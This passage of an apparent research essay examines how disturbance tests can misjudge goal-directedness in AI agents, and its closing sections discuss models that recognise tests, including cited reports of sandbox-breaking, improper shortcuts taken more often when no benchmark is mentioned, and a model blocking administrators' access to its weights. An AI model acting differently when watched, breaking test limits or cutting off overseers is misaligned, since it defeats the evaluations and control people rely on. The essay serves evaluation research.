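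Rajcic and Søgaard accept some forms of measurement. They recommend simulating many agents together and watching for features such as persistence under varying constraints, without assuming that the agents have intentions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests based on intervention, but to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. Either approach could use a disturbance test. The tester would have to leave the second mouse free to react for Rajcic and Søgaard's approach, and look for the stored goal inside the network for the other.

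## Trained agents that the test misjudges

Even when testers agree on a score, it can mislead them about the agent. They can rule out marbles by blocking sensors and replaying actions, and they can test for a goal whose object is missing by adding the object. But some trained agents pursue a goal and still score low, while others score high for other reasons. Sometimes it is also unclear whose goal the score describes.

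### Agents that plan once

Suppose a robot arm looks at a block, plans its next second of movements and carries them out before looking again. If a tester moves the block during that second, the live arm does exactly what a replay would do, so its correction is 0 even though it chose those movements to reach the block.

Many robots work like this. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, report that leading policies trained on human demonstrations act for as long as half a second to a second without using new observations. They attribute this mainly to the policies' short memories. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done and how long they have waited, whereas most of these policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. Committing to a sequence of actions lets them keep going when the current view doesn't determine the next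 move. When the researchers gave policies a long enough memory, those that used new observations most frequently performed best.

Language models can plan this way too. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an "aggressive" agent that guesses unknown facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. If a tester moved a tool this agent needed, the agent would not respond until it tried to pick up the tool.

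To fix the test, the tester could measure correction only from the moment the agent looks again, or move the block before the agent plans and see whether the plan changes. The second option tests for plasticity, as with the striking snake. Both require the tester to know when the agent looks, and the interval between looks can vary. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) describes a method that lets a robot act for longer without looking again while reaching than while grasping, so the same push could get a different result a moment later. The tester could instead delete the queued actions and force the agent to plan again, but that tests an agent that looks more often than the one people will use.

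Committing to a plan is sometimes the better choice. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) changed the scene, the camera view or the robot while ten robot policies were carrying out instructions. Changes that only affected what the robot saw, such as sensor noise, reduced success by 5.4 percentage points less when they began mid-motion than when they were present from the start. For one policy, which carries out 20 actions between observations, most of this advantage came from actions it had planned before the view was disturbed. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that constant replanning takes a lot of resources and can make a robot hesitate, and recommends recording reaction delay and wasted actions as well as success.

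Even when an agent does look, it may correct its course and still fail, so its success rate can miss those corrections. When Pakdamansavoji moved the target block, the arm turned towards the new position within a few steps, in failed runs as well as successful ones. It passed through the block's old position in only 27 of the 150 failed runs. A tester can therefore score the change of direction separately from success. *MAP* (2026) similarly moves objects in the middle of a task and counts how often the agent searches elsewhere, whether or not it finishes. This is a weaker standard than success, because an agent that wandered at random would also visit new places.

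### Maximisers have no set point

In the tower task that Everitt and colleagues set for language models, a taller tower is always better. If a tester swaps a short block for a very tall one, an agent that follows the instruction should use the tall block, even though that takes the tower further from its usual height.

A small calculation shows what this does to the correction score. Suppose a program decides how many trays of bread, *u*, a bakery makes each day. Each tray sells for *p* pounds. The total cost is *u*²/2 pounds, because extra trays require overtime. Then

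profit = pu − u²/2

The program earns the most when *u*, the number of trays it makes, equals *p*, the price in pounds. At the usual price of £10, it makes 10 trays and earns £50. The tester changes the price and compares the live program with a replay that still makes 10 trays.

| Price | Replayed profit | Live profit | Correction | Live minus replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | £30 | £32 | 0.1 | +£2 |
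| £12 | £70 | £72 | −0.1 | +£2 |

At £12, the price change moves the replayed profit £20 from its usual value and the live profit £22, so the correction is 1 − 22/20, or −0.1. The average correction over the two disturbances is 0, the same as for the agent that outputs "right" whatever it observes. The program gets this score because it both takes advantage of good prices and limits the damage from bad ones.

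The fix is to record whether each live result is higher or lower than the replay's. The live program earns £2 more than the replay in both cases. In a warm spell of 10 degrees, the heater with a gain of 9 leaves the room 9 degrees cooler than the replay does, but in an equally large cold spell it leaves the room 9 degrees warmer. Differences in the same direction suggest a maximiser, and differences in opposite directions suggest a set point.

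To use this repair, the tester has to guess what the agent is maximising. The differences can also be small. In the bakery, the gain is half the square of the price change, so a £1 change produces a gain of only 50p. The tester therefore needs large disturbances or many runs.

A defender of the original test could reply that the program controls the gap between the price and the number of trays. It returns that gap to zero after every price change, so its correction for the gap is 1. But closing the gap is only how the program makes a profit at present. If the total cost doubled to *u*², the most profitable number of trays would be half the price, and a program seeking profit would leave a gap.

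### Goals that come later and goals that compete

Suppose an agent has a month to write a report. On the first day, a tester deletes a file that the agent will need in the third week, watches for an hour and sees no response. The tester records no correction, but the agent may have no reason to replace the file yet.

The obvious fix is a longer test. With 20 conditions and 30 copies of the agent in each, a month-long test uses 50 years of agent time. The copies can run at the same time, but the people and suppliers they deal with can't respond to them all at once. Telling the agent that the report is due tomorrow would allow a shorter test, but it may change which actions are worth taking.

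The tester can also disturb things that would help with many later goals. Everitt and colleagues mention acquiring resources as a subgoal of this kind. If an agent recovers money or access it has no present use for, it may well be keeping it for a later goal, though the test doesn't show which one.

A short test can also produce a score that is too high. In Pakdamansavoji's experiments, policies that completed the interrupted instruction were still 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one than without the change. A tester who stopped at the first success would have missed this drop.

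An agent that trades goals against each other appears to pursue each one only weakly. Suppose a heating controller balances comfort against energy use by choosing the output *u* that minimizes (x − 20)² + u², where *x* is the temperature and x = u + d, as before. The best output is (20 − d)/2, which puts the room at (20 + d)/2. A disturbance of 10 degrees therefore moves the room by 5, so the correction is 0.5. A proportional heater with a gain of only 1 would get the same score, even though this controller balances comfort and energy use exactly as its objective requires.

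If the tester removes the *u*² term, which penalizes energy use, the controller holds the room at exactly 20 and its correction rises to 1. The tester has to know about the competing goal to do this, and with ten candidate goals there would be 45 pairs to try.

Developers may also want an agent to score low. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that gives up on a profit target when only fraud would reach it will seem less persistent than one that commits the fraud. Testers should therefore record which methods the agent refused to use, as well as whether it reached the target.

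### Agents that let their users correct them

If a user tells a cleaning robot to leave the kitchen and it leaves, a tester who counted the message as a disturbance would report that the robot failed to resist it. The tester can avoid this mistake by deciding beforehand who may change the goal, but a score that combines this result with others can still hide it.

Suppose one agent accepts 95% of the goal changes that come from its user and 5% of those that strangers have hidden in web pages, while a second agent has these rates reversed. If the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of change, both agents resist half of all changes and get the same score, although only the first behaves as its developers wanted. The tester can fix this by sending each change through both channels and reporting a separate rate for each channel. This doubles the number of runs, and the tester has to make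 sure that the agent can tell the channels apart.

An agent may also be slow to accept a new goal. Pakdamansavoji treats a revised instruction as a new goal and judges success by the revised version. In an exploratory set of 230 cases, policies did 9.4 points worse when the revision arrived mid-motion than when they had it from the start. A tester who gave the agent too little time to adjust could mistake slowness for resistance to the new goal.

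An agent that obeys instructions may still try to stop them from reaching it. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. A tester can treat that access as the candidate variable, restoring it each time the agent removes it and seeing whether the agent removes it again. This requires an isolated copy of the system in which the agent can cut off access, and building one is harder than sending the agent messages.

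### A stored response for every push

Robots trained by imitation often fail to correct errors, so *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) suggests training them explicitly with disturbances. This is sensible, but testers can no longer treat the disturbances used in training as new. A policy trained on enough of them might store a separate response to each, and it would still score highly on the test.

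It is debatable whether that score is wrong. Training kept each response because it led back to the same outcome, so the policy's behaviour is organised to produce that outcome, at least for the disturbances it has stored. Someone who thinks a goal must be a single state inside the agent will say that the policy has no goal, just as the table of moves on the 9-by-9 grid had none. Like that table, the policy may not work outside its stored cases.

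Counting helps to show whether a policy relies on a list of stored responses. A policy needs only 20 responses to handle 20 kinds of disturbance one at a time, but there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five disturbances. If a network trained on a few thousand sequences recovers from nearly all the others, it must have learned something that covers many cases. That could be a representation of the goal, or just a rule such as "undo the last change".

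Testing new combinations is therefore a good fix if the tester knows what the training contained. The tester can rarely be sure of that with a language model, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text. Success alone also doesn't show how an agent succeeded. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent can reach its goal by following a plan, by memorisation or by chance.

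Psychologists also distinguish habits from goal-directed action by changing how much the outcome is worth. Everitt and colleagues note that habits are relatively insensitive to such changes. For example, an experimenter can feed a rat until it no longer wants food and see whether it still presses a lever to get some. Similarly, a tester could tell a language-model agent that nobody needs the report any more and then delete a chapter. An agent that rewrites the chapter anyway may be acting from habit. This method doesn't work for the CoinRun agent, because nobody can tell it that the coin, or the end of the level, has lost its value.

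Repetition out of habit can also look like determination. Everitt and colleagues warn that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so many block measurements don't prove that a model is measuring carefully. A tester could remove the measurement error and see whether the model stops after a few identical readings.

### When something else does the correcting

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) describes robots that walk using joint positions computed in advance, without feedback. A separate controller computes the forces needed to move the joints to those positions. If someone pushes a leg, the controller pushes it back, and a tester who watched only the leg would wrongly attribute the correction to the walking policy.

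Replaying a robot's actions separates the policy's corrections from the controller's only if the tester records the policy's output. When the tester replays the joint positions that the policy sends to the controller, the controller still responds, so the leg recovers just as well as in the live run and the policy's measured correction is 0. Replaying the forces removes the controller's response too, so the live robot does better than the replay and the policy's score wrongly includes the controller's correction. The tester therefore needs access to the signals between the policy and the software around it, which the company selling the robot may not provide.

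Goyal used a similar comparison to find out what corrects small errors in robots. At each state, he injected a small error into an action, then either replayed the rest of the planned actions or let the policy replan. If the error shrinks during the replay, the robot's body and surroundings are correcting it. If it shrinks only when the policy replans, the policy is correcting it. Neither replaying nor replanning reliably shrank the errors, so a robot that replans often is not necessarily correcting its errors.

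The repaired test can also miss an agent that protects its goal in advance. Suppose an agent sets up automatic backups on Monday, and a tester deletes a file on Tuesday. The backup restores the file whether the agent is running live or its recorded actions are being replayed, so the agent scores 0. Starting the replay before Monday won't help, because the recorded actions include setting up the backups. The tester would have to rerun copies of the agent from Monday with different risks and see whether they protect whatever is in danger.

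A variable can also stay steady because the agent controls something near it. For example, a warehouse robot might unload at a bin next to its charger. If a tester carries the robot to the far end of the building, the live robot drives back and recharges, while the replayed one gets lost and runs down. The robot therefore appears to be controlling its battery level. But if the tester moves the bin away from the charger, the robot follows the bin and lets its battery run down, which shows that recharging was a side effect of going to the bin. The tester can discover this only if they think to move the bin.

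### Where the goal comes from and where the agent ends

A language-model agent told to reduce emissions may resist every attempt to distract it, and the same model may resist just as firmly when told to maximise profit. The test is right about both agents, but it is unclear what the result implies about the model. One interpretation is that the model has no goal of its own, only the ability to adopt one. Another is that the model is goal-directed even though the prompt sets its goal, just as a thermostat controls temperature even though someone else sets the dial.

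Testing whether a model is goal-directed is harder when it is playing a character. If the prompt asks the model to play a ruthless trader, it may pursue profit because the trader would. This matters little to anyone whose money the agent is spending, since its orders have the same effect either way, but it matters for predicting the agent's behavior, because the agent may stop pursuing profit when it stops playing the trader.

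To fix this, a tester can repeat the test with different prompts and characters and see what stays the same. If the agent protects its users' passwords in all 12 combinations of three assigned goals and four characters, that behaviour probably comes from training. When a goal appears with only one character, the report should include that character's prompt. However, there are unlimited prompts, and the tester may never try the one that produces a dangerous character.

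The boundary of the agent is just as uncertain. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a language model that controls a robot through tools. The model reads a summary of the robot's situation instead of the raw sensor data, and it makes a new plan when an action fails. If the summary wrongly places a cup on the table, the model will probably send the robot there. This error is a fault in the agent if the summary counts as part of the agent, but a false observation if the agent is only the model. Similarly, if an agent keeps its goal in a file of notes, a tester who edits the file has either changed the agent's set point or disturbed its surroundings, depending on whether the file is part of the agent.

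Testers can try several boundaries. Suppose a model's connection to a database keeps failing, and the surrounding software retries failed requests. These invented figures show how often the task succeeds when the tester replays the model's outputs, switches off the retries, or does both.

| Model | Automatic retries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Live | On | 90% |
| Replayed | On | 80% |
| Live | Off | 85% |
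| Replayed | Off | 10% |

Starting from the last row, adding the retries first gains 70 points and then adding the live model gains 10. In the other order, the model gains 75 points and the retries 5. Either component alone produces most of the 80-point gain, like the two heaters in one room, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The tester should report all four results. Three components would require testing eight combinations, and ten would require 1,024. Someone judging safety should start with the complete system, since that is what will act in the world, and use the narrower boundaries to predict what will happen when developers replace a part.

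### Models that suspect a test

All these repairs assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong goals could behave well, or fail a safety test, when doing so served those goals. An agent might also behave worse in a test because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Language models are good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

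Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests, not whether they behave differently when they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but cites evidence that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

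Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports for Help Net Security that Anthropic's model broke the limits of its test environment less often than an earlier version. But it said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

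Anthropic's internal measurements linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't measure how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives some idea. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence mentioning that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but the result is tentative and comes from one task.

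Disturbance tests are probably easy to recognise because they often involve events that are rare in ordinary use, such as a wall suddenly appearing or a user deleting the same file three times. Common disturbances, such as a lost connection or a colleague's edit, would be harder to recognise as tests, but they are also the ones that training is most likely to have covered. The tester therefore has to choose between a test that the model may recognise and one for which it may have a stored response.

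A tester can also run each disturbance with and without a sentence identifying it as a test. The difference in behavior measures how much the model reacts to being told, but it may be small if the model already treats the unlabeled run as a test. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words.

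Researchers with access to a model's activations can also try adjusting them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Outside testers rarely have such access, and the adjustment could change other behaviour too.

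### Which errors matter most

| Case | What the basic test reports | Repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans once | No correction | Wait until it looks again, or change the situation before it plans | The tester must know when it looks |
| Maximiser | No correction on average | Compare the direction of live and replayed results | Needs a guess at what it maximises, and large disturbances |
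| Distant goal | No correction yet | Run for longer, or disturb resources it may need later | Time, and uncertainty about which goal |
| Competing goals | Weak correction | Change what each goal costs | Many pairs of goals |
| Accepts correction | Gives in to disturbances | Separate users' changes from strangers' | More runs, and a decision about authority |
| Stored responses | Strong correction | Try new combinations, or make the outcome worthless | Knowledge of the training |
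| Surroundings correct | Strong correction | Replay the policy's own outputs | Access to internal signals |
| Side effect | Strong correction | Separate the two outcomes | The tester must think of the other outcome |
| Prompted goal | A different goal for each prompt | Vary prompts and characters | Unlimited prompts |
| Unclear boundary | Depends on the boundary | Freeze the parts in every combination | The number of combinations doubles with each part |
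| Suspects a test | Possibly wrong in either direction | Use ordinary disturbances, with and without mention of a test | Training may have covered them |

For someone judging safety, wrongly low scores are usually more dangerous than wrongly high ones, because they can persuade developers to give an agent access they would otherwise withhold. The maximiser is a particularly bad case. The bakery program scores 0 on average, yet it uses every opportunity and, unlike a thermostat, has no level at which it stops. An agent with a distant goal is almost as worrying, since it may do nothing alarming until long after the test. An agent that plans once is less worrying if it looks again every second, but more so if its plan runs for days.

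Wrongly high scores usually lead to unnecessary caution, but they are dangerous when people depend on the agent to correct problems. If the retry software did all the correcting in the test, the agent may fail when a customer installs it without that software. A robot with a stored response for every push its makers thought of may fail when it is pushed in a way they didn't anticipate.

Test recognition, where an agent can tell that it is being tested, is the most serious source of error because it can undermine every fix in the table. A safety assessor should give little weight to harmless behaviour that appears only in tests the agent could easily recognise. Harmful behaviour deserves more attention, but the assessor still has to check whether the agent misbehaved only because it thought the situation wasn't real.
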